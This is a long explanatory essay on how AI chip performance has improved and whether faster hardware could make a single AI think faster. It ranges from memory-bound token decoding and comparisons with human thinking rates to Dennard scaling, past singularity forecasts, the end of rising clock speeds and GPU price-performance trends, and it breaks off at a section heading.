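# How fast computing is improving, and whether faster hardware could soon make AI think much faster

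## What it means for an AI to think faster

Computing speed is the rate at which a machine does arithmetic or moves data. Faster hardware can let an artificial intelligence (AI) company train a larger model, serve more customers or cut its prices. Under some conditions, it can also shorten the time one AI system takes to work through one problem. Forecasts about the "thinking speed" of AI concern only this last effect. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected a leading AI company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each at 50 times the speed of human thought. Judging such a forecast requires knowing what a language model physically does while it "thinks" and which measure of human thinking speed is being multiplied by 50.

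### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Given "Once upon a midnight", a model that has learned Poe's "The Raven" puts a high probability on "dreary".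 The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it normally produces one new token. The layers must run in order because each needs the output of the layer below it. The passes must also run in order. The model can't start on token 500 until token 499 exists, because token 499 is part of its input. Extra hardware doesn't remove this dependence between tokens, unless it is used to guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses.

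A model can read a prompt much faster than it can write the same number of tokens, because all of the prompt's tokens exist from the start. The model processes them in parallel in one pass, called prefill, and saves its intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. During writing, called decoding, each pass takes in only the newest token and looks up the rest in the cache. *Why Fast LLMs Are Really a Memory Problem* calculates the times for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training), on Nvidia's H100 chip. Reading a prompt of 40,000 tokens takes about 0.76 seconds. Writing then takes about 6.6 milliseconds per token, so 40,000 tokens of output would take more than four minutes.

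### Why writing is slow: memory

The H100 is an accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) like the H100 are the most familiar accelerators, and Google's TPUs are another kind. Makers advertise accelerators by how many floating-point operations they do per second (FLOP/s), and the H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. But the chip has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it, and during decoding the fetching usually takes longer than the multiplying.

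Most accelerators hold the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from there. The processor also has memory of its own, SRAM, which is much faster but takes up far more space per byte. A typical accelerator has room for only tens of megabytes of it, so the weights of one layer come in, do their work and make way for the next layer's. This happens again for every token. Khan (2026) does the division for a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each: 16 GB of weights, read at the H100's 3,350 GB a second, allows about 200 tokens a second. (The calculation for Qwen3-8B comes out lower, at about 150, because after a 40,000-token prompt the chip must also read 6 GB of cache for each token.)

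These speed limits are theoretical, but good software gets close to them. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) derives a minimum of 14.1 milliseconds per token for the model Mistral 7B on a consumer graphics card, and reports 15.4 milliseconds for the author's program on the same card.

Meanwhile, most of the arithmetic units sit idle. By imec's figures, Nvidia's later B200 would have to do about 280 operations per byte it reads to keep them busy. Multiplying a matrix of 16-bit weights by a single vector takes only about one operation per byte. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* explains that work is usually called memory bound when moving data determines its running time, and compute bound when arithmetic does. Prefill tends to be compute bound, while decoding tends to be memory bound.

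Operators recover the wasted capacity by serving many people at once. With a batch size of 64, the chip processes 64 requests in the same forward pass, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. This takes little more time than processing one request. Batching greatly increases throughput, the tokens per second that the system produces for all users together, but slightly reduces serial speed, the tokens per second that each user receives. But the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each request. In imec's model of an H100 serving Llama 3-8B, very large batches add little throughput and slow each user down badly. An operator who charges by the token therefore has a reason to offer less serial speed than the hardware could provide.

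### Three things called "faster"

A new chip can improve operations per second, operations per dollar (price-performance), or token latency, which is the time between one output token and the next. Of the three, only token latency, the inverse of serial speed, measures how fast a single AI gets through a line of thought.

Total computing capacity, price per operation and the speed of a single reply can improve by similar amounts in one chip generation, which is probably one reason people confuse them. By Dean's figures, the B200 performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100 and about 1.9 times as many per dollar, with 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. For a memory-bound model on one chip, the added bandwidth shortens the wait for each token, rather than the added arithmetic. The three measures diverge when a company buys more chips instead of better ones. A thousand H100s do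 a thousand times the arithmetic of one at the same price per operation, but if each runs its own copy of the model, no user's reply arrives sooner. If the chips share a single copy, each reads only a fraction of the weights, which cuts latency until the time spent exchanging partial results cancels the gain. A price cut lets a company run more copies on the same budget without making any of them faster.

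They can also diverge by design. The WSE-3, a chip Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, reads its memory at 21,000 TB a second in Dean's table, compared with about 3.6 TB a second for the H100. This memory is SRAM, and the chip has only 44 GB of it, about half the amount of HBM in the H100.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that a GPU's clock speed is a poor measure of an AI's thinking speed because producing a single token can take millions of clock cycles. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second and synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second, so comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that an AI thinks at least ten million times faster than a person. On Nvidia's A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and a typical large model does about 200 of them in a row for each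 token. A token that takes 6.6 milliseconds spans several million cycles.

### A thousand copies, or one copy a thousand times as fast

Suppose a problem needs a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long, and a model writes 50 tokens a second. One copy finishes in 33 minutes. A thousand copies working in parallel produce a thousand chains, but they also take 33 minutes. One copy running a thousand times faster has the same throughput as the thousand copies, 50,000 tokens a second, but finishes its chain in two seconds.

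The thousand copies are just as good as one faster copy when the work divides into independent parts, like labelling a million documents or searching a large body of code for security holes. They also help when a quick, reliable test can pick the one good attempt out of a thousand. Steinhardt (2023) made a similar point in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, arguing that a large AI workforce would most affect tasks that can be split in advance into subtasks the model does reliably, or that have a clear automatic measure of success. Serial speed matters when each step depends on the result of the last, as in a long proof, or in debugging a program whose next fault appears only after the previous one is fixed. It doesn't shorten the hours a laboratory experiment takes to run.

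Leaving aside the hardware it needs, the fast copy is never the worse choice here, because it could write the same thousand chains one after another in the same 33 minutes and use what it learned from earlier chains in later ones. But running a model faster means running far fewer copies, and total output falls. Steinhardt estimates that an operator can replace k^3 copies of a model with one copy that runs k^2 times faster. With k = 10, one copy running a hundred times faster replaces a thousand copies, and total output falls by 90%. Dean worked out an example for hardware he projected for 2027. A thousand of these servers could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy would run 30 times faster, but there would be 440 times fewer of them, so total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Both results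 come from calculation, and Dean's assumes that the links between the chips cause no delays.

### Measuring AI speed against human speed

Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which puts human thought at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Dividing a system's serial speed in tokens a second by 13 shows how it compares with human thought, so 130 tokens a second is 10 times human speed, 1,300 is 100 times, and 13,000 is 1,000 times. Dean's figures don't quite match. Fifty times human speed would be about 650 tokens a second, but his table for the end of 2027 lists 430, or about 33 times human speed. The table also lists 600,000 copies, while his summary gives a million.

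Other choices of human rate are at least as defensible. Steinhardt used 380 words a minute for thought and 1.33 tokens per word, which makes about 8.4 tokens a second. According to the review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for comfortable narration, or 2.7 and 3.6 tokens a second, so 3 is a fair round figure for speech.

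| Serial speed of the AI | Thought at 10 words a second (13 tokens) | Thought at 380 words a minute (8.4 tokens) | Reading (5.3 tokens) | Speech (3 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 tokens a second | 10x | 15x | 25x | 43x |
| 1,300 tokens a second | 100x | 150x | 250x | 430x |
| 13,000 tokens a second | 1,000x | 1,500x | 2,500x | 4,300x |

The same machine can be 100 or 430 times as fast as a person, depending on what the person is doing. The highest of these human rates is ten words, or 13 tokens, a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that typing conveys 10 bits of information a second, close to their figures for Tetris, StarCraft and memorizing cards. They count five characters to a word and about one bit to a character, because English is so predictable that each letter adds little information. By the same conversion, ten words a second would be 50 bits a second, more than the 28 to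 45 they list for reading. If their figures are right, multiples based on 13 tokens a second understate how much faster the AI produces output.

The figures in bits are also uncertain. The same table gives about 13 bits a second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that the measure covers only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task, not the processing behind each choice.

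A more basic problem with measuring thought in words is that people don't think only in words. Xie and Alanwar review cases of severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, in which patients could still do algebra and reason about what other people believe. Some healthy adults report hardly any inner speech. Words per second measures how fast people put thoughts into language, and nobody has a good way to convert that into the speed of thought itself.

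Tokens are an imprecise measure of thinking for models too. One token may be a comma and another the decisive step of a proof, and models differ in how many they use for the same task. Speed also trades off against quality, since a smaller model with fewer layers writes faster but makes more mistakes. Steinhardt preferred the term "sped-up worker" to "sped-up human" because the model will fail at some things that people find easy.

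*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects the comparison by tokens altogether. It puts the brain's computation at around 10^15 FLOP/s and a forward pass at 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so a brain's worth of arithmetic could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. On this view, a model that writes 50 tokens a second is not thinking faster than a person in any meaningful sense. That is a reasonable objection to treating a token as a unit of thought. It has less force when the multiple is used only for tasks that the model and the person can both do, because what matters there is how soon the answer arrives, regardless of how much arithmetic it took.

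## 1965 to 2012: rising clock speeds, the forecasts built on them, and why clocks stopped

Until about 2004, computer buyers had little reason to distinguish more computing from faster computing, because each new processor had more transistors, cost less per operation and finished the same program sooner. The early forecasts of machines that think fast date from this period, and they are easier to understand alongside the physics that let transistor counts, cost and speed improve together.

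### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip's clock is the regular pulse that keeps its transistors in step. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not its clock speed. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore saw that this number had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he revised the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years.

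Moore mentions speed in one sentence of his article, where he expects smaller circuits to run faster "for the same power per unit area". Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to achieve this. In a MOSFET, the standard transistor of digital chips, a voltage on one terminal (the gate) controls the current between two others. They proposed shrinking every dimension by a factor of k, cutting every voltage by k, and raising the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, while the current and the capacitance (the charge the circuit stores per volt) both fall by k.

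The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by k. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k². The area falls by k² too, and the heat from each square millimetre doesn't change. Dennard and colleagues built transistors at two sizes, with k = 5 between them, and their electrical behaviour matched closely once rescaled. A typical chip generation had a k of about 1.4:

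| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Switching time | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock speed, if switching time sets it | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | none | 1 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips has twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock, but produces no more heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law couldn't have lasted for decades without it, because a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually have melted.

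With a new generation every two years, this recipe doubles the clock speed every four years. Real clock speeds doubled faster than that. Intel's timeline of its processors lists 6 MHz (million cycles a second) in 1982 and 66 MHz in 1993, a doubling about every three years. By late 2000 the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz, 23 times faster than the 1993 chip, a doubling about every 19 months. Over those seven years the features on the chip shrank only 4.4-fold. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the voltage fell from 5 to 1.7 volts, a factor of about 3. Much of the remaining speedup came from designs that did less work in each clock cycle, so useful work per second was already growing more slowly than clock speed. Clock speeds also rose more, and voltages fell less, than the recipe called for, so each square millimetre of chip was getting hotter.

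### What the forecasters extrapolated

Forecasters of machine intelligence mostly extrapolated the cost of computing. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, assumed that this cost halves every four years. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million. He equated the whole community of computer scientists with ten thousand such machines, which would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later.

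At that point the machines would join the research that makes computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human community as 1, x the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines. Solomonoff wrote

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c,

with A = (ln 2)/4, so that a community of constant size 1 halves the cost every four years. Spending adds researchers, and the added researchers make the next round of spending go further. Together the equations give

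dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because the growth rate rises with the square of c, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at the initial price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity (R = 0.1), that date is about 11 years away. Solomonoff noted that such infinities usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, so he instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that costs would keep falling exponentially. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

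These equations describe a growing number of machines, not a single machine that thinks faster, so they are closer to the previous section's thousand copies than to its one fast copy. Solomonoff did add an afterthought in favour of one large machine over many small ones, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists are limited to what they can convey in speech.

The roboticist Hans Moravec also worked with total operations in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he explains that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the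 retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. His 1974 estimate, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, was about 10^12, based on counting switching operations in the brain, so his estimate rose a hundredfold. Nvidia's H100, at about 10^15 operations a second, exceeds the 1998 estimate, although it isn't cheap and its operations are simpler than general-purpose instructions.

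In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the software for self-aware machines would take many false starts, so the machines would probably arrive only once hardware was much more powerful than the brain. He also mentioned a possibility he called far-fetched, that a human-equivalent mind could run on weaker hardware but be "literally slow". The opposite case, in which the software arrives late and the hardware has power to spare, matters more for later forecasts. The first human-equivalent machine might then run faster than a person from the beginning, provided its work can use the extra power.

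The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident than Solomonoff about technologies nobody had found yet. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he traced another price-performance trend, calculations per dollar, back through vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical machines, and argued that a new technology would take over when chips could shrink no further.

### Transistors and neurons

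To estimate speed, writers usually compared processor clock rates with the firing rates of neurons. By this measure, a 1 GHz processor is ten million times faster than a neuron that fires 100 times a second. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 clock cycles, the processor would still be 10,000 times faster.

The argument depends on how many steps must happen in order. In one second, a signal can pass through a chain of at most about 100 neuron firings, however many billions of neurons take part. A machine with enough parallel circuits could work through that chain in 100,000 cycles, or a tenth of a millisecond. The brain's total number of operations doesn't refute this, because extra operations can run in parallel on extra hardware.

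The comparison omits the time needed to bring data to those circuits, which is much of the reason a language model takes millions of cycles to produce a single token. Nobody knows whether 1,000 sequential cycles is the right number to allow for a neuron, either. The comparison is decent evidence that physics permits thought much faster than ours, but it is not an estimate of how fast any existing program runs.

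The ratio between computer and neuron speeds also depends on whether one uses the switching speed of transistors or the clock speed of processors. In 2001 Intel had laboratory transistors that switched a trillion times a second, ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. But a signal has to pass through many transistors in each clock cycle, so a processor's clock runs more slowly than its transistors switch. Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) reports that a 20 to 25 GHz processor would need transistors this fast, which works out to 40 to 50 switching times per cycle.

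### If the fast machines do the research

In a 1996 essay, revised as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what happens to a two-year doubling of computing speed when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In his opening lines, the doubling first takes two years, then two years of work, then two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researcher experiences them. Papworth (2005) quotes these lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

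Suppose AIs as fast as human engineers take over chip design. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years pass in one calendar year. The following doubling takes six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

After ten doublings, Yudkowsky's machines are 1,024 times faster, and less than two days remain before the end of the fourth year. Solomonoff reaches infinity through similar mathematics, but with a growing number of machines rather than faster ones.

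The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its premises. One is that only thinking takes time. Developing a chip also means building factories, waiting for equipment and running wafers through a long series of physical steps. If one of the original two years is thinking and the other is work that doesn't speed up, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, and never less than one. Computing speed then doubles about once a year, which is fast, but it never becomes infinite. Very fast designers might find ways to shorten the physical steps, but they would have to keep shortening them without limit for computing speed to become infinite.

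The argument also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needs 50% more than the last, the intervals shrink more slowly and add up to eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every doubling takes two years, as before. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows down.

In a post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses computer chess to argue that gains in ability get harder. Over more than 30 years, computing power and algorithms improved exponentially while chess ratings rose in a roughly straight line. This gives the argument some support, but the straight line is partly a result of how the rating scale is defined. A 100-point advantage means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a straight line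 in rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chess record also doesn't show whether chip design gets harder in the same way.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later imagined Intel's engineers of 2008 working with computers from 1998, or with sealed machines from 2018. He admitted that he couldn't know how much their pace would change, but he thought anyone who predicted a tenfold acceleration from the better machines would be far off. His judgment counts against the idea that faster tools speed up research in proportion. It is weaker evidence against the original argument, in which the computers replace the engineers, because Intel's engineers got better tools every year while their brains ran at the same speed.

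The premise that failed first was the plainest one. Processor clocks stopped doubling, with human engineers still doing the research.

### Intel's forecasts of 10 and 20 GHz

Intel, then the largest maker of processors, did not expect clock speeds to stop rising. In December 2000 it presented a transistor 30 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. In the press release, which Miller (2000) copied to a mailing list in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, Intel promised processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt, within five to ten years. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, gave the same range. The fact sheet that AnandTech published gave 2005, the early end of that range.

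Forecasts became more ambitious in 2001. In June, Intel (2001) expected processors with a billion transistors and "speeds approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007. In November, Intel (2001) set a goal of 25 times as many transistors at ten times the speed, with no increase in power. In the same announcement, Intel described heat and leaking current as fundamental problems, and its director of components research called them "the biggest issues for this decade". Intel expected new transistor designs to solve them.

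These forecasts had some basis in laboratory results. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz at room temperature. The industry's road map had forecast that the gate length, a crucial dimension of the transistor, would be no shorter than 140 nanometres by then, but the best designs had already reached 90. The fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 2.2 GHz overall, but the parts of it that matched the experimental module ran at 4.4 GHz, so the module was a little more than twice as fast as its commercial equivalent. Later in 2002, according to DVHardware, Intel's president Paul Otellini expected the next chip to reach 5 GHz and its successor 6 GHz.

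In July 2007, when the 20 GHz processor was due, the new desktop chips in Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide* ran at 2.33 to 3.0 GHz. The clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of about seven. The transistor forecast was much more accurate. Intel's timeline lists a 3.8 GHz processor with 1.16 billion transistors in 2010. A 2012 model had 1.4 billion transistors but ran more slowly, at 2.9 GHz.

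### Why the clocks stopped

The power a chip uses for switching is approximately

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where the capacitance is that of the circuits that switch in a typical cycle. Raising the clock tenfold at a fixed voltage means ten times the power. A lower voltage helps twice over, because of the square.

By a rough calculation, the chip Intel forecast for 2005 would have used 8.5 times as much power as the Pentium 4 of 2000. It would have had 6.7 times the frequency (10 GHz, up from 1.5) and 9.5 times as many transistors (400 million, up from 42 million). Shrinking features from 0.18 to 0.07 micrometres would have reduced the capacitance of each transistor to 0.39 of its old value, and cutting the voltage from 1.7 to 1 would have reduced the square of the voltage to 0.35 of its old value. The product of these four factors is 8.5. The real figure would be lower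 if many of the new transistors were memory, which switches less often. Still, to keep power constant by lowering the voltage alone, Intel would have had to go down to about 0.34 volts.

The supply voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, which at that time was around 0.3 volts. Below the threshold it still passes a little current, which depends exponentially on the voltage. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt makes a transistor leak roughly ten times as much when it is off. Across hundreds of millions of transistors, this leakage becomes a large part of the chip's power use, even when the chip does no work. Lowering only the supply voltage leaves too little voltage above the threshold to switch the transistor quickly. The supply voltage therefore settled near one volt.

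Dennard and colleagues had described this weakness in 1974. How steeply a transistor turns on depends on its temperature, not its size, so the off-state current was the one part of the transistor's behaviour that their scaling rules didn't scale. Scaling it too would have required dividing the absolute temperature by k, which for their k of 5 means cooling the chip from about 300 to 60 kelvin. At 5 volts the problem was small enough to ignore.

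Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer, which by 2001 was 0.8 nanometres thick, or about three layers of atoms. According to the November 2001 announcement, Intel's new insulating material cut this leakage more than 10,000-fold, and by 2003 the company had found compatible metals for the gate (Intel, 2003). But a better insulator doesn't make the turn-on curve steeper, so it didn't lower the minimum voltage.

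With the voltage fixed, a generation with k = 1.4 reduces each transistor's capacitance to 0.71 times its old value and raises the clock speed by a factor of 1.4, so the power of each transistor stays the same. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. To avoid any increase, the designer would have to run the new chip at 0.71 times the old clock speed. Rambus, a chip company, says more generally that once threshold and operating voltage stop falling, a new generation can't deliver its full gain in performance within the old power limit.

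Even with perfect cooling, wire delays would have made 10 GHz hard to reach. When every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of k, its resistance rises by that factor and its capacitance falls by the same factor, so a signal takes as long as before to cross it. Dennard and colleagues pointed out that long connections therefore don't benefit from faster transistors. The delay was a minor problem in 1974, but it takes up more of each clock cycle as cycles get shorter.

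### More processors instead of faster ones

In September 2004, Otellini (2004), in *Keynote Transcript*, told developers that for about two decades performance "had a surrogate measure called megahertz", and said the coming change was chips with two or more processors, called cores. He still promised higher clock speeds over time. Intel also cancelled Tejas, a successor to the Pentium 4 planned for mid-2005. Bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* attributes the cancellation to the success of the Pentium M, Intel's more efficient laptop chip.

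Two cores looked attractive because of the power formula. Near its limits, a processor needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so power rises roughly with the cube of the clock speed. If a core's clock speed and voltage are both reduced by 20%, it uses 0.8³, or about half, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and together can do 1.6 times the work. But any one sequence of instructions runs 20% slower, so the buyer gets the extra performance only if the program can divide its work between the cores.

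Single-thread performance measures how fast a processor gets through one such sequence. It grew 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018, according to a 2018 lecture by John Hennessy and David Patterson, two pioneers of processor design, cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Performance doubles in 20 months at the earlier rate and in 23 years at the later one. Over a decade, that is the difference between a 66-fold increase and a gain of a third. Growth slowed more than clock speeds alone would suggest, because designers had also been finding ways to do more per cycle, and those were running out too.

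Graphics processors had been parallel from the beginning, since the colour of one pixel rarely depends on the colour of the next. According to Peake's chronology, Nvidia released the first GPU that supported CUDA, its system for running ordinary calculations on graphics hardware, in 2006. Neural networks suited GPUs well because multiplying a large table of numbers consists of many small multiplications that don't depend on each other, and training can process many examples at once.

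In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two consumer graphics processors (GPUs). It won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and other researchers soon moved to GPUs. Each GPU had 512 arithmetic units running at about 1.5 GHz, the clock speed of the Pentium 4 in 2000.

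## 2012 to 2026: how fast AI chips have improved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI chips, lists the model of GPU used to train AlexNet at 1.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does 67 trillion. Most of this 42-fold gain comes from having 33 times as many arithmetic units. Each of the H100's 16,896 units does a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so the chip reaches 67 trillion operations a second at a clock speed of just under 2 GHz, compared with 1.5 GHz for the older chip.

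The H100 also has circuits that multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers at once, at 990 trillion operations a second. By that measure, the gain over ten years is about 600-fold. Published growth rates for AI chips differ mainly because they are based on different circuits and number formats.

### Operations per dollar

In 2022, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable models, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but that sample is small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew 49% a year for 24 accelerators that companies had bought, which means it doubled about every 1.7 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues estimated a doubling time between 1.7 and 2.46 years in *How Much Progress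 Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

| Estimate | Data | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit operations per second | 33% | 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit operations per second | 40% | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 16-bit operations per second | 41% | 2.0 years |
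| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, by spending, 2023 to 2025 | bit-operations per second | 49% | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3) |

The two Epoch AI studies differ partly because 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units is no longer a good measure of an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does 62 trillion such operations a second, slightly fewer than the H100, but more than twice as many 16-bit operations. The 2026 estimate multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise the result, but the block-multiplying circuits count in full.

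The studies also weight chips differently. In the 2022 data, a GPU that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a best-seller. The 2026 figure weights each chip by its share of spending, so it also rises when buyers move to a better chip that was already on sale. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the interval for machine-learning GPUs corresponds to 25% to 57% a year, which overlaps most of the 36% to 66% that Epoch AI gives for 2023 to 2025.

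Epoch AI got 49% a year by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly values of performance per dollar. The first and last values alone give 40% a year. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, which is 2.5-fold in two and three quarter years. The two rates differ because growth was uneven. The values rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation. A straight line fitted to that curve passes below both ends. Repeating the fit with the spending table on Epoch AI's page puts the first quarter 29% above the line and the last 9% above it, so the line rises threefold while the data rise 2.5-fold.

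The first quarter was high because nearly a third of the recorded spending went to a mixed group of chips, including Google's TPUs, that offered 60% more performance per dollar than the H100. By the end of 2023, the H100 accounted for 86% of spending. The stated interval measures how well a line fits these twelve quarters, not how typical they were, and they include only one large change of chip generation.

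These price-performance series partly reflect profit margins. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on that quarter. But Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If Nvidia cut its margins, price-performance would jump without any change in the chips.

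### Where the extra operations came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the gain per chip in his 2023 Hot Chips conference talk, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning*. He compared the K20X of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. He attributed a factor of 16 to smaller number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions and 2.5 to finer transistors. TechPowerUp attributes a further factor of 2 to "structural sparsity", which brings the combined gain to a factor of 1,000.

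Smaller number formats help because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. The complex instructions run the matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. A processor spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, however little arithmetic it triggers. The first matrix units, in 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 blocks of numbers in one cycle, doing 64 multiplications and additions, so each operation accounted for little of that energy. Sparsity lets the chip skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

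Dally's factor for transistors looks too small. On the same two chips, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which uses neither shorter numbers nor matrix units, rose 17-fold, from 3.9 to 67 trillion operations a second. That growth must have come from more and faster arithmetic units, and a finer manufacturing process supplied much of the room for them. His split probably credits design with some of the gains that came from having more transistors. Measured in doublings, his factors for new number formats and matrix units make up about three quarters of the overall improvement. Epoch AI credits them with only about half of the improvement since they were introduced.

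Most of the largest gains can't be repeated. Blackwell chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a number needs at least one bit, so at most two halvings remain. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes running models below 4 bits as a hard and unsolved research problem. Matrix units can grow larger, but once instruction overhead is a small part of energy use, enlarging them saves little more energy. Nvidia also freed space on the B300, released in 2025, by removing nearly all of the 64-bit units that scientific computing needs, so almost no space remains to be gained that way.

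Finer transistors are still a repeatable but slow source of improvement. By Dally's accounting, they added about 10% a year. The 17-fold rise in 32-bit arithmetic performance works out to 33% a year, but the chips also drew more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated power of each year's best Nvidia GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

### Huang's law

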